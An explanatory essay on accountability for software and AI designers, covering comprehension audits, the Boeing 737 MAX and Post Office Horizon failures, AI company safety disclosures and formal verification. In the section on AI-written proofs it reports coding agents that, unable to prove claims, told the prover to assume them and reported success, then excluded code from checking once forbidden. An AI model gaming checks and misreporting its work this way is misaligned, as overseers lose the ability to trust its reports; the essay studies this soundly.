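Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure designers' understanding directly, through what they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would choose and study a piece of work, such as a new data set or a change to the training method. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like an oral examination. The team would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. At least one team member would have to be able to answer questions about each important aspect, and the auditors would look for signs that the team understood the work when they approved it, rather than only after preparing for the audit.

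The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the development process. For the findings and their analysis, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

A team fails if it has a single critical gap in its knowledge, or if its understanding of an important part is generally poor. For example, it would fail if it could not justify a major design decision or gave evasive answers about how the code behaves. A team with a lesser gap, such as one left by an expert who has just resigned, can pass on the condition that it fixes the gap by a deadline. After a failure, the company must hold back every system that depends on the work, even from internal use, until the team has closed the gap. If failures recur, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything.

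The auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a share *f* of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. These figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every failure they meet.

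Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading criteria are immature, and that a pilot with no failures could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect when they don't.

Designers can also understand a system without judging it well. The proposed criteria do not count a mistake of scientific judgement in a team's findings as a failure of comprehension. The developers of Epic's first model could probably have explained exactly how they used billing codes and doctors' orders to define sepsis, which would have met the criteria.

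## Whether designers act on and disclose what they know

Designers who know about a danger can still release the system and keep quiet. People who would trust designers to manage risk expect four things to prevent this. Customers avoid a firm with a reputation for dangerous software. Courts can make the firm pay for the harm it causes. Engineers have a professional duty, often written down in a code of ethics, to put the public's safety first, and conscience may lead them to do so even without a code.

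These forces work only under certain conditions. Reputation protects people only if buyers find out about a fault and care about the people it hurts. Liability works only if victims can trace the harm to the software, which a refused loan applicant rarely can. A medical regulator can revoke a doctor's licence, but most software developers don't need a licence. An engineer with a conscience may have no say over whether the software is released.

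Designers have less reason to act on or disclose the faults they know about when they face deadlines and rivals, and when other people bear the harm. A missed deadline has a definite cost this quarter, while the harm from a fault is uncertain and may come years later. Rivals make delay more expensive because a firm that waits alone can lose its market, even if every firm would prefer that all of them took longer.

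### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. Just ordering the agent to be careful doesn't solve the problem, because the principal can't easily see whether the agent obeyed. In the loan example, the public relies on the bank to lend responsibly, and the bank's directors rely on their data scientists.

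Suppose the data scientists discover that the model understates the risk for seasonal workers. This year it will approve 100 loans that a corrected model would refuse, and all of them will end in default. As before, each default costs the bank $6,000 and does $8,000 of harm to the borrower, so the bank will lose $600,000 and the borrowers $800,000. Correcting the model would cost the bank $1 million and prevent $1.4 million of harm. The correction is worth making if everyone's losses count, but it would leave the bank $400,000 worse off.

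Liability can change the bank's calculation. If *q* is the probability that someone traces the harm and makes the bank compensate the borrowers, the bank gains from correcting the model when

600,000 + *q* × 800,000 > 1,000,000,

which holds only when *q* is above 0.5. The bank also influences *q*, because the evidence is in its own files. If it decides to leave the fault alone, the threat of liability gives it a reason to hide what it knows.

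A similar conflict can arise inside the bank, between the firm's interest in safety and the interests of an employee who knows about a danger. Suppose a more serious fault would cost the bank $3 million, so the directors would want to correct it. The head of the modelling team will get a $20,000 bonus if the model goes live by 30 June, and she will lose it if she reports the fault. If she says nothing, there is a 10% chance that someone will later show that she knew, and she would then lose a job worth $150,000 to her. Her expected penalty for silence is therefore $15,000, which is less than the bonus, though many people in her position would report the fault anyway.

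### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and, in some conditions, tended to lift the nose too far. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. It acted when a sensor showed too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. On the Indonesian flight it did this more than 20 times.

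The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX as safe, but Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer act as "authorized representatives", first-party assessors who check designs against FAA rules and approve them on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the MAX. The panel did not condemn delegation, which most aviation authorities use because it gives them expertise they lack. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

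Boeing classified the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake in normal flight as "major". Aviation engineers sort failures into "minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic". By the usual standards, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one should happen no more than about once in a billion, and no single fault may be able to cause it. A design that relied on one sensor could meet the standard for major failures, but not the one for catastrophic failures.

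According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the classification rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it immediately. This assumption was consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing tested it in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate a failed sensor. On the real flights, the failed sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left the classification unchanged.

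Some people at Boeing had seen signs of problems with MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on internal emails, presentations and interviews. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four authorized representatives, Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, knew of this result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and he did not pass them to the FAA.

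Boeing also treated a failure analysis as an internal document, so the FAA never reviewed it, according to The Columbian's account of a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. In that analysis, Boeing identified a failed angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but accepted the risk as extremely remote. However, the House committee concedes that Boeing had no obligation to share the 10-second result.

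Other decisions had a clearer commercial motive. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. In March 2016, hours after two senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. The committee could not establish, however, that Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that FAA flight-test employees did know MCAS now operated over a wider range, and that the inspector general blamed poor communication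 within the FAA as well as between the FAA and Boeing.

In January 2021, Boeing settled the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* by admitting to a conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion. According to the Department of Justice, Boeing's deception got it a favorable decision on pilot training that was based on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only Boeing employee whom prosecutors charged.

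The pursuit of profit does not fully explain Boeing's conduct, because the crashes were a financial disaster for the company. In January 2020 it estimated that grounding the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. A company that looked only at its long-term profits would have told the FAA everything and paid for the training. But the people who ran the programme faced more immediate pressures. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with stock for keeping to the schedule. Others at Boeing knew that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly and that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond, but the engineer told the committee that he knew none of this when he approved the more powerful version.

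Some employees did act on conscience. Besides the representative who raised concerns in 2016, a plant supervisor named Ed Pierson told his general manager in 2018 that problems on the production line made him hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson testified that he cited the military's practice of stopping production in such cases, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." But in a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

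Legal liability came late and unevenly. In 2024 the government found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty to fraud, Fortune (2024) reported. A judge rejected the plea deal. In November 2025 he dismissed the case at the prosecutors' request, though he made clear that he disagreed, as Wicho reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (2025). Boeing's directors and officers also won dismissal of a shareholder suit over later safety failures, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. Victims' families were still taking damages claims to trial in 2026.

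Aviation's overall record suggests that manufacturers can sometimes assess their own work. The international panel noted that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years, under a system that relied heavily on delegation. Still, one modest conclusion is that employees cannot stand in for a regulator if they fear their managers and the regulator doesn't know what to ask them. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

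### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in 1999 and 2000. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches under contract, used it to record sales and balance their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally made the subpostmaster pay it. The Post Office also prosecuted many subpostmasters itself, although it was the supposed victim and had a financial interest in the outcome. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon evidence.

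English law made that evidence easier to use. Until 2000, a party who relied on a computer record in court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this rule in 1997. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had argued for the change because prosecutions could fail on technical requirements. In place of the rule, courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs.

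Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was tried for theft in October 2010. The Post Office called a Fujitsu engineer as a witness and told the jury that Horizon was a robust system. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had met to discuss a bug, affecting about 60 branches, that made discrepancies disappear from a subpostmaster's screen but left them in the Post Office's accounts. Nobody told Misra's lawyers about the bug, although, according to notes of the meeting, news of it could affect court cases and give branches grounds to blame Horizon for shortfalls.

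In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the engineer had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and breached his duty as an expert witness. The engineer later told a public inquiry that nobody had properly explained that duty to him. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness but did not tell the people he had helped to convict, and continued to defend Horizon in public. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon's reliability and failed to investigate or disclose them. Parliament quashed hundreds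 more convictions in 2024.

The Post Office could truthfully say that Horizon handled the great majority of transactions correctly, but this was weak evidence about whether a disputed shortfall was real. Suppose 12,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, which makes 144,000 accounts a year. If the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 5,000, it is right 99.98% of the time and still produces about 29 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 29, half the shortfalls investigators see are false.

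None of the incentives that should keep designers careful worked well in the Horizon case. Errors cost the subpostmasters money, while the Post Office recovered its supposed losses from them. Fujitsu had a contract to protect. Concern for reputation encouraged hiding faults, since every prosecution relied on the public's belief that Horizon worked.

The legal presumption contributed to the convictions, but people disagree about how much. In the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), ministers asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and suggested that any reform should cover evidence generated by software such as Horizon, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. DIGIT reported that the government also maintained that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that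 no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court.

The government is right that a dishonest prosecutor can mislead a court under any rule. The old rule was also less demanding than it sounds. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that shop tills were working properly. But a stricter rule would at least have made the Post Office produce evidence of reliability before the trial, and a defence lawyer could then have asked what faults the witness knew about. Such a rule would have helped most where staff were incurious rather than dishonest.

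The presumption still appears to be in force. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and the government promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", but its consultation page had none as of September 2026. The Solicitors Journal has called for urgent reform, citing revelations that courts service staff in England and Wales had covered up a software bug that hid or overwrote evidence.

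### Ordinary disclosures and codes of ethics

The Boeing and Post Office cases became famous because the failures were severe, so they can't show how often designers conceal what they know. Privacy labels offer a broader sample. Apple and Google require app developers to state what data their apps collect, and researchers can compare these statements with what the apps do.

*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared iPhone apps' privacy labels with the apps' behaviour. Among apps labelled as collecting no data, about 80% contained software from a tracking company, and about 69% contacted a known tracking address the first time they ran. Containing tracking software doesn't prove that an app collects data, but contacting a tracker is better evidence. Google's version of the labels is no more accurate. In *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, Khedkar, Soliman and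 Schlichtig (2026) cite their earlier finding that none of the 20 most downloaded Android apps had a correct description of its data collection.

Not all of this is dishonesty. Khedkar and her colleagues surveyed 41 Android developers and analysed online discussions involving another 642. Most developers said they knew what data their apps collected, but they were less sure how to fit it into Google's categories. More than a third of those surveyed did not categorise the data at all, often because they believed their apps collected nothing personal. One developer said he avoided the form by collecting as little data as possible.

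The direction of the errors could help separate confusion from concealment. A developer who misunderstands the form should sometimes report data that the app doesn't collect, while one who wants to look good will only leave things out. But developers who don't know what their borrowed code does will also leave things out, so even a strong pattern of omissions wouldn't prove bad faith. Whatever the cause, users can't rely on a label that nobody has checked.

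If honest but careless developers are part of the problem, a code of ethics might help by reminding them of their duties. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), using the code of the ACM, a large professional society for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 briefly described ethical dilemmas at work. They told some participants to consider the code and did not mention it to a control group. The code had no observable effect on the answers.

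The experiment is good evidence that showing people a code is not enough. It is weaker evidence about professional duty in general, because the dilemmas were hypothetical and nobody stood to lose a bonus or a licence. Many participants may already have known what the code would recommend, in which case the obstacle in the workplace would be pressure rather than ignorance. A code could matter more if a developer could cite it when refusing an order and a professional body would support the refusal.

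### The record of AI companies

Frontier AI companies have made many public promises about safety, and outsiders have begun to check whether the companies keep them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023 and 2024. They broke eight commitments into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

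These scores measure what companies disclose, which is not always what they do. A company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. Even so, a promise that outsiders can't check gives the public little to rely on, and the large differences between companies suggest that some could have disclosed more.

Companies also choose which test results to publish. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish tests of a model before and after its developer adds safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could do after getting around them, and tests with safeguards show how well the model refuses dangerous requests. Readers need both, since a model that refuses such requests may still be dangerous if someone can disable the refusals. Bowen and colleagues reviewed disclosures for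 models available in early 2025 and found that OpenAI had published detailed results of both kinds for its o1 model. Anthropic had concentrated on tests without safeguards and Google on tests with them. Meta had summarised its work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks in one vague sentence, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had published no safety evaluation for its V3 model. No law required OpenAI to be so open, so companies can disclose voluntarily, but the public could not count on every company to do so.

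The pledges that six developers made to the White House in September 2026 are too recent to score.

AI companies have also withheld their work to their own disadvantage. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt, and the model was weak by later standards, but OpenAI did delay a release over a danger it could not yet demonstrate.

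Anthropic, a much larger company, made a similar choice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its designers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

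Anthropic's six-week training delay is a substantial sacrifice in an industry where rivals release new models every few months, and it is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety. The safety benefit is less clear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since the company can still make much of its progress through smaller-scale research. The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that could easily be wrong, and it leaves out the benefit of having better security when training begins. Anthropic also decided for itself how long to wait and what would count as enough improvement, and it can change those decisions.

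OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret. The company announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

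The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company that works with outside evaluators still has secrets to protect, including details that could help someone steal or misuse a model, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. A company could also use such a rule to punish unwelcome candour. OpenAI had let outside testers examine its internal monitoring that year and made changes after they found gaps, so it was open to at least some criticism. But colleagues who saw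 the dismissals had to judge what would happen if they spoke to an evaluator. If the rules on what they may say are unclear, some will stay silent even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

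## What proofs and tests can establish

Outsiders usually can't tell from a company's statements whether its engineers kept quiet about a fault. But they can check every step of a mathematical proof without relying on anyone's honesty, and if they have access to a system, they can repeat a test on it. A proof supports only the exact claim it proves, though, and a test directly covers only the conditions the testers tried.

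### How formal verification works

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, build a mathematical model of the system, prove that the model meets the specification, and have a computer check the proof.

Imagine a hospital pump that delivers a drug. A very small neural network reads a sensor value *x*, which always lies between 0 and 1, and sets the dose in millilitres per hour. The specification is that the dose never exceeds 2.5, whatever the reading. The model is the network's own arithmetic. The network has two neurons, *a* and *b*, and each outputs zero when its sum is negative:

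*a* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*b* = max(0, *x* + 1)

dose = *b* − *a*

An engineer who tried a thousand readings would learn nothing certain about the readings in between. Interval arithmetic covers all of them at once by carrying the lowest and highest possible values through each step:

1. Since *x* lies between 0 and 1, 2*x* lies between 0 and 2, and 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1. Negative values become zero, so *a* lies between 0 and 1.
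2. *x* + 1 lies between 1 and 2. It is never negative, so *b* also lies between 1 and 2.
3. The dose is lowest when *b* is as small and *a* as large as possible, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. It is highest when *b* is as large and *a* as small as possible, which gives 2 − 0 = 2.

The dose therefore never exceeds 2, which proves the specification.

The true maximum is lower than 2. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same reading, so it paired the largest *b* with the smallest *a*. But *b* reaches 2 only when *x* is 1, and *a* is then 1, not 0. If the hospital lowered its limit to 1.8, this calculation could prove neither that the pump was safe nor that it was dangerous.

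A verifier can get a better answer by splitting the range of *x*. When *x* is at most 0.5, *a* is 0 and the dose is *x* + 1, which lies between 1 and 1.5. When *x* is at least 0.5, the dose is (*x* + 1) − (2*x* − 1) = 2 − *x*, which also lies between 1 and 1.5. So the dose never exceeds 1.5, and the pump meets the stricter limit. The extra precision takes more time, because every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases.

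In the last step, a program checks that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines by accepted rules. Engineers often write long proofs in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Lean, which includes a checker. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), recommends a checker of only a few thousand lines, small enough for people to examine completely. Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of its checker, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so one version may catch a mistake in another. As long as the checker rejects bad steps, it doesn't matter whether the person or AI that found the proof was careless or dishonest.

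### The record of verified software

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its developers completed their main proof in July 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C code and took up 200,000 lines itself.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a proof that connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each operation should do, a more detailed design states how, and the C code implements that design. The team proved that the design does only what the specification allows, and that the code does only what the design allows. They later extended the proof to the machine code that a processor runs. They still assume that the hardware, the start-up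 code and some hand-written low-level code work correctly.

Student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had exposed 16 faults in the C code before the team began serious work on that part of the proof. The proof exposed another 144. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. A systematic test campaign would probably have found some of these faults, so the figures don't measure how much better proof is than testing.

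CompCert has faced a more demanding test. It is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and its developers proved that its main stages preserve the code's meaning. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote software that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong, so the researchers did not need to know the right output in advance. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs.

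The researchers found six such bugs in CompCert's front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover. One made CompCert treat −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two further bugs came from its model of a PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. But after about six years of processor time, the researchers found no wrong translations in the version then under development. CompCert was also the only compiler they tested in which they found no bugs in the optimising stages.

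Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers and have machine-checked proofs. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers agree with one another. By comparison, the bug reports of four ordinary systems included 12 protocol bugs from a single year.

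Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. For instance, one program crashed when a request arrived in two pieces instead of one. Two bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of one system so that it could carry out the same request twice, and the altered system still passed verification. Its developers replied that they had known about this gap and did not consider it a bug.

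The other three bugs were in the verification tools. Because of one of them, the tool that managed the process approved any program, however wrong, whenever the program searching for a proof crashed. The tool stopped reading after the verifier's message that it had found no errors, so it missed the next message, which reported the crash.

### Larger neural networks

Useful networks have far more neurons than the pump's two. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking such properties of networks like the pump's is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also verified properties of an experimental system that used 45 networks of 300 neurons each to advise drones how to avoid collisions.

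Modern tools handle much larger networks by quickly computing bounds on a network's outputs and splitting the problem into smaller cases. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, can work on some image classifiers with millions of weights. The properties these tools check are usually narrow, such as whether a particular photograph keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. The verifier has to start again for each new photograph.

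Frontier AI models are many thousands of times larger, which makes proofs harder, and their requirements are also hard to state precisely. Engineers can easily write a limit of 2.5 millilitres per hour as a formula, but not a requirement like "gives no dangerous medical advice". They can more easily prove things about the ordinary software around these models, such as a program that stops a model from sending money without a person's approval.

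### Proofs written by AI

Expert labour has long been the main expense in proving software correct. Klein and colleagues spent about 2.2 person-years creating the seL4 kernel and 20.5 proving it correct. Nine of the 20.5 went into general tools. The team estimated that proving a similar kernel correct would take only about six person-years, but such a kernel would still cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary one. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) observes that most developers have therefore relied on code review and testing.

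AI is changing how proofs are written. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that it could complete many difficult proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager". According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), general coding agents can now replace systems designed specifically to write proofs, and they get better results.

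In early 2026, de Moura reported that Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. By June, Lean was presenting a version of the theorem in which the user sets the size limit.

A "compressor" that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, since decompressing would return the original. Ruling that out depends on the project's other theorems and on zlib's existing tests, which the new version passed.

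In April, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent attack the new library with 105 million generated inputs (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). The agent found no memory faults in the proved code but found two faults elsewhere. A 156-byte file that listed an enormous size for its contents could crash the part that opens archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, and affected every version of Lean.

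*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the best figures on how much human time it takes to produce verified software. Philipp, who works for a German security company, supervised AI agents that wrote and verified encryption and communication software. For one encryption method, a junior developer had needed about six weeks (240 working hours) to produce a comparable program and proof. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents, one-fortieth of that time, or about one-twentieth if he counts his reviews and the preparation of the agents' instructions. He calls this single comparison "illustrative only". For most of the software, the agents proved only that it would not crash in certain ways, not that it computed the right result.

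Some faults passed every proof. In a program for secure connections, an agent swapped two items in the formula for an encryption key. The proofs still passed because no specification covered the order of the items, and Philipp discovered the mistake only when the program failed to communicate with a standard one. In another program, the agent could not prove some claims, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent began to exclude pieces of code from checking.

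De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true of a finished proof of a fixed claim, but Philipp's agents changed what they had to prove. Someone other than the agent must control the specification and look for hidden assumptions.

People still have to write and review the specification, which limits how much time AI can save. Suppose this takes one week and the proof takes nine. If AI makes the proof 40 times faster, the total falls from 10 weeks to about 1.2, so the whole project is only about 8 times faster. Proof is still getting cheaper. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) cut its cost by up to 30.9% compared with the strongest rival method.

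### What a proof leaves out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Many other questions about programs are at least as hard, such as whether a program will ever refuse a loan. Suppose a procedure could answer that question for every program. To find out whether some program *P* stops, someone could write a new program that runs *P* and then refuses a loan. The new program would refuse a loan exactly when *P* stops, so the procedure could be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

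This result rules out a universal safety checker, but it matters less for a particular system. Engineers can write programs that are easy to prove correct, and a regulator could require the designer to supply the proof.

A more serious limit is that a specification can differ from what people need. On the two fatal 737 MAX flights, Boeing's MCAS software responded to a faulty sensor as its designers had specified. A proof that the software met this specification would have been valid but would not have prevented the crashes. A requirement that no single faulty sensor could make the software repeatedly push the nose down would have ruled out the design, but someone had to think of it and accept the cost.

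Engineers can check a specification against a more general one. Klein and colleagues, for example, proved that seL4's specification keeps programs from changing data without permission. Engineers can also break a program on purpose to see whether verification detects the fault, as Fonseca and colleagues did. But they have nothing more general to check the most general specification against. De Moura accepts that a specification for a medical device or a voting system involves values as well as logic, and argues that writing it down at least lets people see and dispute those values.

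De Millo, Lipton and Perlis questioned the value of trying to prove programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result. In their view, proofs about programs never go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to read.

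Machine checking is the best reply. A computer checks all 200,000 lines of seL4's proof, so people can concentrate on examining the checker and the specification. Tests of CompCert also suggest that such proofs are reliable in practice. But De Millo and his colleagues also objected that real specifications are complicated and keep changing, and that objection has held up better. One new feature changed less than 5% of seL4's code but invalidated so many assumptions that the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof. AI may reduce that work too.

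The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a running program is a physical process, and logic can't guarantee what a physical object will do. A proof shows only what follows from assumptions about the machine, and people have to test those assumptions by observation. Several computer scientists replied angrily that nobody had claimed otherwise. The logician Jon Barwise answered in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that all applied mathematics has this limit. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about a model, and the calculation is still useful.

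Fetzer's argument is a reason to list a proof's assumptions and test them, though Barwise is right that it is no reason to give up verification. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Kim, Daly and colleagues showed that a program could alter data on many memory chips just by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not apply to such a chip.

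### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to extend this approach to powerful AI. Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as less than a one-in-a-million chance of a particular harm. No one needs to understand the neural network if a simpler program checks each of its plans and allows only those that come with a proof.

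Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), replies that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world well enough. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would require an accurate model of the human body and detailed data about the people exposed to it. He doubts that AI will soon remove these obstacles.

Supporters can answer that a model need not be exact if the verifier allows for its errors. Suppose an AI controls the charging of a large battery that must stay below 60°C, and engineers know their model's predictions are never wrong by more than 5°C. The verifier can then approve only plans with a predicted temperature below 55°C. This works because engineers can measure the model's errors. It would not work for a rule against manipulating people, since nobody can yet define manipulation precisely or put a reliable limit on the errors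 of a model of human behaviour. The proposal therefore looks promising for machines and software, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant.

### Proving that someone followed a secret rule

Sometimes outsiders can't see the specification. A tax authority can't publish its rule for choosing which returns to inspect, because people would learn how to avoid inspection. But taxpayers may still want to know that the authority applies the same rule to everyone. Kroll, Huey and colleagues explained in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) how cryptography can show this.

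The first tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before making any decisions, the authority combines its rule with a long random number and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. It publishes only the code. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from the code, and the authority can't feasibly find a different rule that produces the same code.

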